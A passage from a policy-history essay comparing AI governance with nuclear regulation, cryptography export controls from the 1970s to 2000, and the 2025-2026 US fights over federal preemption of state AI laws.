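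The courts could also restrain the AEC. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC applied it narrowly, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs reactors in Maryland, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's approach "makes a mockery of the Act". The new AEC chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal. He told the industry that the AEC would now act as a referee and not fight the industry's political battles.

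In 1970 and 1971, another safety study tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor. About 90% of the cooling water flowed out through a broken pipe, which suggested that it might not reach an overheating reactor core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the result was worrying. The AEC tried to keep the findings quiet while it prepared new requirements, and withheld them even from the Joint Committee. The news got out anyway, and the AEC held 135 days of hearings.

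Critics had long argued that the AEC could not be trusted to regulate the industry it promoted. In 1974, Congress gave reactor regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and most of the AEC's other work to the Energy Research and Development Administration. President Nixon had asked for a separate licensing agency after the Arab oil embargo, presumably to get reactors approved faster, so the reform had support from people who wanted faster approvals as well as those who wanted more caution. Separating the two roles took twenty years, but it left the new commission's safety judgments less exposed to pressure from development programmes.

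Walker and Wellock, who wrote their history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, partly defend its predecessor, the AEC. They say that the AEC's regulatory staff often imposed requirements against the industry's wishes and made cautious assumptions about accidents. The average time for a construction permit rose from about one year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, but this does not by itself prove greater caution, because the staff's caseload grew by about 600% in those years while the staff grew by about 50%.

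### The weapons plants

The 1974 reform left the weapons plants to regulate themselves, first under the Energy Research and Development Administration and, from 1977, under the new Department of Energy. Self-regulation had been less unusual in the 1950s, when private factories also faced few federal pollution rules. The difference between weapons plants and private factories grew after Congress passed strict laws on water pollution in 1972 and hazardous waste in 1976. The Department of Energy argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants from the waste law.

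The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had used large amounts of mercury to make lithium for hydrogen bombs. In 1983, the Department of Energy released a previously secret report showing that the plant had lost, or could not account for, more than two million pounds of the metal. Environmental groups sued, and in *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984) a federal court ruled that the federal hazardous-waste law applied to Y-12 and that the plant had violated the Clean Water Act by discharging pollutants without a permit.

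Congress added outside oversight in 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The independent board can investigate weapons plants, but the Secretary of Energy can reject its recommendations. In April 1992, the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past violations of water and waste laws at a uranium plant. Congress responded that October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which allowed states to fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous-waste rules.

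The weapons plants are the clearest nuclear example of security weakening civilian oversight. They handled some of the same pollutants as private industry but for years resisted the rules that applied to it, and secrecy kept neighbours and state officials from learning what had gone wrong. The later reforms are harder to interpret. When Congress let states fine the plants in 1992, the Cold War was over and the Department of Energy had stopped much of its weapons production. Congress might have been less willing to do so if the military had still urgently needed the plants.

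### International control

The Baruch Plan was an early attempt to make nuclear technology safe for everyone. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. It built on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, and proposed an international authority to own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities. Baruch added that countries that broke the rules should be punished, and that no great power should be able to veto the punishment.

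The two sides disagreed over the order of steps. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and it also objected to the inspections and the loss of its veto. The American proposal would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had the only bombs, whereas the Soviet proposal would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check for a hidden Soviet programme.

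The Soviet Union blocked the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The failure fits Sears's finding that macrosecuritization depends on agreement among the great powers. Better terms might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and may never have intended to give it up.

The failure of the negotiations also affected American law. Congress had passed the 1946 Act while they were under way, and provided that a later treaty would override any conflicting part of it. The Act also banned exchanges of information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. When the talks failed, the ban, which might have been temporary, stayed in force for years.

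The superpowers later agreed on a narrower measure, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and mainly restricted other countries. Members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, a system of accounting and international inspection that checks whether they are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers do not have to accept inspections of their weapons programmes. The United States and the Soviet Union could support the treaty because both wanted fewer nuclear states and neither had to disarm first.

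### The four questions applied

| | Weapons production | Civilian reactors after 1954 | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decided?** | The president and the AEC, later the Department of Energy | The AEC, then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with review by courts | The president; the Senate for the 1963 treaty |
| **By what procedure?** | Executive decisions, with little outside regulation until the 1980s | Licences, with public hearings from 1957 | Executive decisions, then a treaty |
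| **How much was public?** | Very little | A good deal, though the AEC withheld some safety findings | Weapon designs were secret, but people could measure fallout |
| **Slower or faster?** | Faster | Faster at first, then slower as reviews and lawsuits increased | Faster overall; the treaty ended American tests in the atmosphere but not underground |

The AEC had a central role in all three activities for nearly thirty years, so the agency involved cannot explain why they developed so differently. The visibility of harm explains more. Anyone with the right equipment could detect fallout, and residents knew when a company planned a reactor nearby. But for decades, most people outside the Y-12 plant did not know how much mercury it had lost, and weapons production was the last of the three activities to be restrained. Secrecy was probably not the only cause of this delay, because the military's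 need for bombs also protected the plants.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The American government owned the nuclear programme before Congress decided how to regulate it. In 1946, there were no private reactor companies that could sue, lobby or threaten to move abroad. Today, however, private companies own the most capable AI models and most of the computers that run them. A government that wanted an AI version of the Atomic Energy Commission would have to seize or buy existing businesses.

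Nuclear weapons also require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and difficult to produce. Inspectors can weigh these materials and keep accounts of them. Anyone who obtains an AI model's weights can easily copy them. Advanced chips are a closer equivalent because few companies can make them, but they have many ordinary uses, so inspectors who counted them would not know what each one was doing. Better software can also get more out of the same number of chips.

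Nuclear technology also had few commercial users at first. By August 1955, a year after Congress opened the technology to industry, only five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants. In 1962, 14 reactors were in operation or under construction, few enough for the AEC to examine each one separately. The AEC also had to persuade companies to take part, which helps explain why it worried so much about burdensome rules. AI companies have not needed persuading. ChatGPT reached more than 100 million users within months of its release. A regulator that stopped an AI model could disrupt many people's work, though these users may also notice some of the model's faults themselves.

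These differences also affect how much the government can keep secret. In 1946, it employed or paid most of the people who knew how to make an atomic bomb, and had already kept much of their work secret. By contrast, universities and companies around the world have published much of what engineers need to build AI systems. A Restricted Data rule for AI could cover future discoveries, but it could not make this published information secret again.

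## Cryptography export controls and how they were lifted

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It resembles AI more than nuclear power does, because it is mostly software, people can copy it at almost no cost, and by the late 1970s university researchers were publishing important discoveries about it. The US government licensed encryption exports as munitions until 1996 and kept strict controls on them until 2000. The controls slowed a civilian technology, and companies, researchers and some legislators spent most of the 1990s trying to end them.

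### How software became a munition

*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) traces the controls to the years after World War II, when almost all buyers of encryption equipment were armed forces and governments. The State Department therefore put all encryption on its list of munitions, whatever its purpose. It took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, so the NSA helped decide whether foreigners could buy products that would make their communications harder to intercept.

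The Commerce Department normally licensed exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and it considered whether foreign companies already sold the same thing. The State Department did not have to consider this, and it required a separate licence for each named customer. Getting a licence could take weeks or months, and software companies that sold through shops and resellers often did not know who their customers were. Congress had given the president broad authority over arms exports, most recently in the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, but had not voted on whether encryption belonged on the list of controlled arms.

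By then, encryption was acquiring civilian uses. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie, who later co-wrote the history of the controls, and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly. The next year the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for its own unclassified data and for businesses. IBM had designed it, but the NSA insisted on a key less than half as long as IBM had proposed, according to *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019). Many people suspected that the agency wanted to be able to break DES.

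### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the organizers of an engineering conference that papers on encryption might break the export laws. The conference went ahead, though some professors presented their students' work so that their universities would defend them if necessary. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, later said that Meyer had acted on his own.

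*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the secrecy order against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The university applied for a patent on Davida's encryption device in October 1977. Six months later, the Patent Office told him that he would face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked to anyone except federal agents. The office gave no reason or end date for the order and no information about an appeal. Three engineers in Seattle, including Carl Nicolai, received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. An NSA history, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), records that Inman had chosen to "err on the side of national security" in Nicolai's case.

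After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October. The formal appeal procedure apparently played no part in Davida's case. A *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (Bremer, 1978), which seems to concern his order, credits its lifting to contacts by the university's administration. Inventors without a university's support might have found it harder to get an order lifted. A U.S. Congress report says that secrecy orders could stay in force without review until 1979 because of the national emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950. For two decades, more than 4,000 were in force at any time.

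Inman then asked for broader powers in a 1979 speech, calling for encryption research to be secret from the start, much like Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. Diffie and Landau say that the government sought such control and failed to get it. Leung writes that the government had already extended the Restricted Data category to cryptography, but that fits the events less well, because Inman would have had little reason to ask for a power he already had.

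A committee of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel considered compulsory review of papers before publication. It rejected the idea, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. Instead, it proposed that authors could voluntarily send papers to the NSA and ignore its advice. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, reaching an agreement with the authors in both cases. Davida, a committee member, dissented because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. That did not happen, but the NSA remained worried that a major discovery might be published.

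### The dispute over civilian computers

In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which put the NSA in charge of protecting the government's computer systems, including those that held "sensitive but unclassified" information. An internal NSA memo from 1992, quoted by Leung, says the agency "engineered" the directive to take this job away from the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. In 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, widened the range of unclassified information the government could restrict. His successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy the next year after protests from industry and civil liberties groups.

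Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the Bureau of Standards, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), responsible for unclassified civilian systems. The NSA could give only technical help, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*. The two sides mostly agreed that government computers needed better protection. GAO's testimony on the bill, *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), found that NSDD-145 already addressed much of what the bill was meant to do. They mainly disagreed about whether a military intelligence agency should be in charge.

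Congress had given the civilian agency, NIST, the legal authority, but the NSA still had much of the influence. The new law had some effect, and in 1988 the civilian agency renewed its approval of DES although the NSA objected. But NIST still depended on the NSA's expertise, and in 1989 the two agencies signed an agreement on working together. NIST (1991) told other agencies that the Act and a classified presidential directive had clarified the division of work, so part of the arrangement was secret. NIST also wanted to adopt RSA, a public-key method that industry already used, as the federal standard for digital signatures. Under pressure from the NSA and the FBI, it instead proposed an NSA design in 1991 and adopted it in 1994, although most of the comments it received were critical.

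### What 40 bits meant

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a software company, agreed on faster export approval for certain products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and an attacker who tries every possible string will eventually find the right one. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities:

2<sup>40</sup> = 1,099,511,627,776, or about 1.1 trillion keys

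2<sup>56</sup> ÷ 2<sup>40</sup> = 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536

A 56-bit key, the length DES used, took 65,536 times as much work to break as a 40-bit key. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month by trying roughly 400,000 keys a second. The table shows how long the same computer would have needed for longer keys.

| Key length | Example | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
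|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Products covered by the 1992 agreement | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1 month |
| 56 bits | DES | 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | About 5,500 years |
| 80 bits | The government's Clipper chip | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 92 billion years |

Even 40-bit encryption could hinder NSA surveillance if enough people used it. The agency's equipment had a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, so it could not spend even a minute decrypting each one. When few people used encryption, it marked a message as interesting, but this clue would disappear if everyone encrypted their messages.

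A series of public demonstrations showed that 40-bit keys gave banks and companies little protection against a determined attacker. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a 40-bit message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. That June, thousands of volunteers found a 56-bit DES key after searching for about three months. In July 1998 a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built for less than $250,000 found a DES key in 56 hours. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

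The export limit also weakened encryption in the United States, where strong products were legal. Large American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad, and maintaining two compatible versions was expensive, so many companies sold the weaker version everywhere.

### FREAK and Logjam

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s, programmers added weak "export-grade" methods so that American websites could communicate with foreign browsers. Many servers still supported these methods in 2015, long after the export rules had changed.

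In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which affected websites including the NSA's. An attacker who controlled part of the network could change a browser's opening message so that it asked the server for an export-grade key. The server would reply with a 512-bit RSA key, and some browsers accepted it although they had not asked for one. RSA keys are longer than DES keys because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number into two primes, without trying every key. Factoring a 512-bit number had been a major research project in 1999. By 2015 it took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, after which the attacker could read or alter the traffic.

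Researchers announced Logjam two months later. It used a similar trick with Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key, but the flaw was in the protocol rather than in particular browsers. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of preliminary calculation on that prime, an attacker could break individual connections in roughly a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Export controls were one cause, because programmers would have had much less reason to write the old methods without them, but programmers could also have removed those methods years before.

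### How the controls came off

The first big fight of the 1990s was over a government plan to allow stronger encryption while keeping a way to decrypt communications. In April 1993 President Clinton approved the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones. Government agencies would hold copies of the keys, a system called *key escrow*, and give them to police who had legal authority for a wiretap. Officials had developed the plan in secret. Using the chip was voluntary, but companies that did would find it easier to export their products.

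All but two of the 320 comments the government received on the plan were negative, according to Leung. Companies thought that foreigners would not buy a phone that American police could listen to. Civil liberties groups feared that the chip would later become compulsory. Even the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected. An AT&T researcher also found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the police access. The Justice Department bought about 9,000 devices to start the market, but other buyers bought fewer than 8,000. A 1996 version, in which private companies would hold the keys, also failed.

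In 1991, the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program. Copies soon appeared abroad, and in 1993 federal prosecutors began investigating whether he had illegally exported a munition. MIT Press then published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book, and it dropped the investigation in January 1996 without explaining why.

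*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, found that export controls had weakened many products sold in the United States. It recommended looser controls and wide commercial use of encryption. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had received security clearances, and the committee concluded that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified information. This undermined the usual official reply that critics would agree if they knew what the government knew.

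In December 1996 the administration moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. The change was smaller than it appeared because the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) also imposed new national-security and foreign-policy controls. State Department staff moved to Commerce to administer them, and the Justice Department gained a role too. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they promised to develop products that allowed access to keys.

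Two plaintiffs argued in court that the controls violated freedom of speech. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. He won in a district court, and in May 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before they did. A district judge dismissed the case in 2003. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued so that he could post encryption programs on his website for a course. He lost in 1998, but in April 2000, after the government had lifted the main controls, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

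Congress pressured the administration without passing a law. In 1993 Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill to relax the controls, but she dropped it after Vice President Al Gore promised a new approach to key escrow. Members later proposed several more bills, and by 1999 more than half the House had cosponsored Representative Bob Goodlatte's bill to allow exports of strong encryption and prohibit compulsory government access. Not all legislators wanted looser rules, and in 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a version of an earlier Goodlatte bill that would have required police access to encryption products sold in the United States.

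Foreign competition made the controls harder to defend. In the early 1990s, a software trade group counted 210 encryption products from other countries and 288 from the United States. In *International Cryptography*, Schneier (1999) says that officials first claimed there were no foreign products and later that the foreign products were bad, and that both claims were wrong. In 1998 the United States and other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, freed mass-market products with keys up to 64 bits from controls but ended a broader exemption for encryption software. Stronger mass-market software therefore came under control in more countries, but members could still decide how strictly to license it.

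In September 1999 the White House announced that it would give up most of the controls, and the new rule took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to sell encryption with keys of any length to foreign businesses and individuals after a technical review. A company could start exporting 30 days after the bureau received its complete application, unless the bureau objected. Retail products could also go to foreign governments, but other exports to governments usually still needed a licence. Programmers could post free source code online if they told the bureau where it was. Bans on exports to seven countries remained. In October 2000 the bureau removed the waiting period and the special treatment of government buyers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

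### Which pressures mattered most

Leung compares encryption with aerospace and biotechnology and concludes that companies won the fight over exports. In her account, researchers were essential in the 1970s, when they broke the government's near-monopoly on knowledge of encryption, but mattered less once companies were selling it. The 2000 rule mostly supports this. It gave companies access to the foreign customers they wanted, and in it the government promised to act if the European Union gave its own companies an advantage. Most of the 19 people and organizations that the Bureau of Export Administration listed as commenting on the rule were companies or trade groups.

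The exemption for free source code suggests that the lawsuits mattered more than Leung's ranking implies. Free software earned exporters little money directly, but it was what Bernstein and Zimmermann had wanted to publish. The government may have given up this control to avoid losing it in court. Researchers also made foreign competition possible by publishing methods that companies abroad could use.

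The aerospace comparison shows that commercial pressure alone was not enough to loosen export controls. American satellite makers also faced foreign competitors and wanted looser controls, yet in 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites back onto the munitions list because members feared that American companies were helping China improve its missiles. Leung points out that aerospace companies depended on government contracts, which gave the government more power over them. Encryption companies had many private customers, and their software, unlike a satellite, could be sent by email. The biggest difference may have been Congress, which tightened the controls on satellites while many of its members were trying to loosen those on encryption.

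The security agencies may also have had other ways to get what they wanted. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly worked to weaken commercial encryption products and standards. If the agency already expected to do this in 1999, it would have needed export controls less, though the documents do not show that this was why the administration changed the rules.

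### Legislators and the pace of encryption

Treating encryption as a security matter had nearly the opposite effect to the one Abiri and others fear for AI, because the controls slowed the technology down. Even the FBI, which supported the controls, accepted that they might have reduced the speed and volume of encryption sales in the United States. They were not the only obstacle, since encryption was also hard to build into other products, and its use grew less after 2000 than many people expected.

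This fits the distinction between hazard and rivalry framing. The NSA and the FBI warned about what criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would do with encryption, so they wanted less of it. The companies used a commercial version of rivalry framing, arguing that foreign firms would take the market if the United States kept its controls.

Officials bypassed Congress for most of the important decisions. They put encryption on the munitions list, and presidents used directives to expand the NSA's role and approve Clipper. The main statute behind the Commerce Department's controls expired in August 1994, but President Clinton kept the controls in force by declaring an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and renewing it every year. Most exporters probably noticed little change beyond the paperwork.

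Ordinary politics ended most of the export controls, as lobbying, lawsuits, public comments and bills in Congress made them too difficult for the administration to keep. However, the administration loosened them using the same emergency powers it had used to maintain them. Congress never passed a law to protect encryption exports, so a later president could have tightened the rules again without a vote. Congress took back authority most clearly in the Computer Security Act, which covered the government's own computers, not exports.

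### Model weights and hosted access

AI model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software. A government cannot recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it, just as it could not recall PGP. Export controls on AI models therefore work best before publication. A rule against exporting American weights also does little if a buyer can download a comparable Chinese model such as DeepSeek's R1, though it may still matter if the American model is much better.

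Controls on AI may also need a numerical limit, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. The 40-bit limit on encryption exports quickly became outdated as faster computers made the permitted products less secure. A limit on training computation could also become outdated, because better training methods could make a model below the limit as capable as an older one above it. Officials would therefore need to keep revising the rule.

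The legal argument is less likely to carry over to AI. Bernstein and Junger argued that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. Weights are billions of numbers that no one can read that way, so a court might treat publishing them as distributing a machine. A developer could reply that researchers share weights to communicate scientific results. Voluntary review would also be harder for AI. Wallerstein notes that cryptography in 1982 had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, while AI researchers now publish many thousands.

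Training a frontier model also costs far more than writing encryption software. Zimmermann wrote PGP largely by himself, but a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of money, so a government can find the few companies able to train one. These companies are also less united against export controls than the software makers of the 1990s were, since OpenAI and Anthropic asked for strict controls on chip exports to China in 2025.

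The biggest difference between AI and encryption software is hosted access, in which a developer keeps the model's weights on its own computers and customers send questions over the internet. Encryption software ran on the buyer's computer, so the seller usually lost control of it after the sale. A company that hosts a model can identify its customers, record what they ask and cut them off. It can also offer a restricted version in one country and a full version in another without shipping two products, so export limits need not weaken the model that Americans use.

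The encryption rules contained a small precedent for controlling a service. Under the 2000 rule, internet and telephone companies could use any encryption product to serve the general public, but they needed a licence to provide services specifically for a government, such as running a private network for one of its agencies. A government could similarly let an AI company serve foreign businesses but require permission to serve foreign armies. Customers could still conceal their identity by using intermediaries, and the company would lose control of the model if someone stole its weights.

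The case is also of little help in judging whether removing a restraint on AI would make people safer. Strong encryption helped criminals hide, but it also protected ordinary people's messages and bank accounts, so the 2000 rule had security benefits. A more capable AI model might help defenders find software flaws or help attackers exploit them, and the balance could differ between models.

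## The race with China in United States legislation, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, the president, some legislators and many companies have used a security argument against restrictions on AI in the United States, whereas in the encryption dispute security officials wanted restrictions and companies wanted them removed. They say that the United States is racing China and that state AI laws slow it down. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so state laws are the main AI-specific restrictions on American developers, and federal preemption would remove them.

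### The moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, that would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. The Senate's version would only have kept states that regulate AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Using a budget bill was convenient because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate.

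House Speaker Mike Johnson said that 50 states "hyper-regulating AI" would have national security implications, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a fellow Republican, replied that she could not imagine "destroying federalism" for ten years. IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers* quotes a narrower argument from Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, who said that some of the more than 1,000 state bills dealt with fundamental questions of national security.

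Rossen's point could be right even without a race with China, because a state legislature has no intelligence agencies and may never see classified test results. But the moratorium would not have moved those questions to Congress. It contained no federal safety rules, so it might have left them unanswered for ten years.

State politicians mostly defended their laws as consumer protection. More than 260 state lawmakers wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, including those on children's safety. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise. IAPP's *A view from DC* attributes her reversal to a letter in which 130 organizations criticized the final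 wording. Blackburn said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and online privacy.

Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment striking the moratorium, according to the official log in Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to strike the measure after the compromise collapsed.

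Katie Britt of Alabama was undecided in June, but she held that the country should do nothing that might inhibit it from winning the AI race, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025). She too voted to strike the moratorium. A senator can evidently accept the premise about China and still reject the measure it was used to justify. But the moratorium was already bound to fail by then, so her vote is weak evidence of what she would have done if she could have saved it.

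Opponents also used the language of leadership and could make their case without denying the rivalry with China. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, welcomed the result as a chance to write a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership".

### The defence bill of 2025

According to The Dispatch, Cruz told reporters after the vote that the moratorium would "absolutely" come back. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets military policy. Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, reproduced a report in which the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, confirmed the plan. A defence bill suited the claim that AI was a security matter, and because Congress passes one every year, leaders can attach proposals to it that might fail alone.

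The case for preemption was economic as well as about China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure rested on the association's own assumptions.

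President Trump supported the attempt, but it met much the same resistance as the first. According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, Scalise conceded in early December that the defence bill was not the "best place" for preemption. Congress passed the bill without it.

Another proposal for the same bill, the GAIN AI Act, used the argument about China to justify restricting the industry. It would have required manufacturers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia and a trade group objected that this would make it harder for American chip makers to compete with China, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). Congress left this proposal out of the final bill too. Because both sides had appealed to the rivalry with China, that appeal alone cannot explain the outcome.

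### Trump's order on state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order did not cancel any state law. Instead, it told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in several ways:

- The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
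- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and had to deny some federal broadband money to states that kept them.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had to explain when its own statute overrides state laws that change the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

The broadband money totaled about $21 billion, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). A state that depended on it might drop a law that federal lawyers could never have defeated in court. According to Farmer's *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI* (2026), states could keep enforcing their laws in the meantime unless a court stopped them.

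The order relied on weaker powers than its security argument suggested. Trump used lawsuits, conditions on grants and agency statements, which presidents also use in disputes over schools and pollution. He did not declare an emergency or use export controls. Still, he was using executive power to seek what Congress had refused twice in six months. The privacy group EPIC objected to the order for that reason, and its director, Alan Butler, wrote that a president cannot eliminate state laws.

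Colorado shows how such pressure might work without a court victory. The order singled out the state's 2024 AI Act, which required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, but in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a version that mainly requires notifying the people affected. EPIC said this removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed, but Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it.

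Utah's HB 286 is the clearest case of federal pressure on a frontier AI bill. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate majority leader in a letter that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the letter and reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, defeated a sitting state senator in a primary that June with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

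### The state laws that passed

Meanwhile, other states passed frontier AI laws. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act in December, eight days after Trump's order. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and their main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
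|---|---|---|
| **Safety plan** | Developers publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks | Developers publish a similar plan |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| **Takes effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

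These laws do fairly little to slow developers down. A developer has to write a plan, publish it and follow it, but does not need the state's permission to release a model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first approved would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the prohibition.

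Legislators who passed these laws did not necessarily reject the argument about rivalry with China. Publishing a safety plan probably delays a model by days, if at all, so even a legislator who worried a great deal about China had little reason to oppose requiring it. The China argument may have helped weaken the laws even though it didn't stop them, but a governor who only wanted to keep AI companies in the state would have made similar changes.

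California's SB 813 and Illinois's SB 315 are part of the same wave of state measures. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. Such a system encourages developers to accept outside checks without requiring them to do so.

### Bills in Congress in 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that combined federal rules with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers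 from 42 states warned that the industry would use the preemption to get state measures struck down in court.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the state laws and would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers in those areas, but they could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. In his statement in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte mentions both protection from catastrophic risk and America's position as the global leader.

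Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the FRONTIER Act would impose civilian regulation on AI developers, and its compulsory audits would go beyond what SB 53 requires. It could still leave developers with fewer constraints overall. For example, it might prevent states from requiring audits before release.

### September 2026

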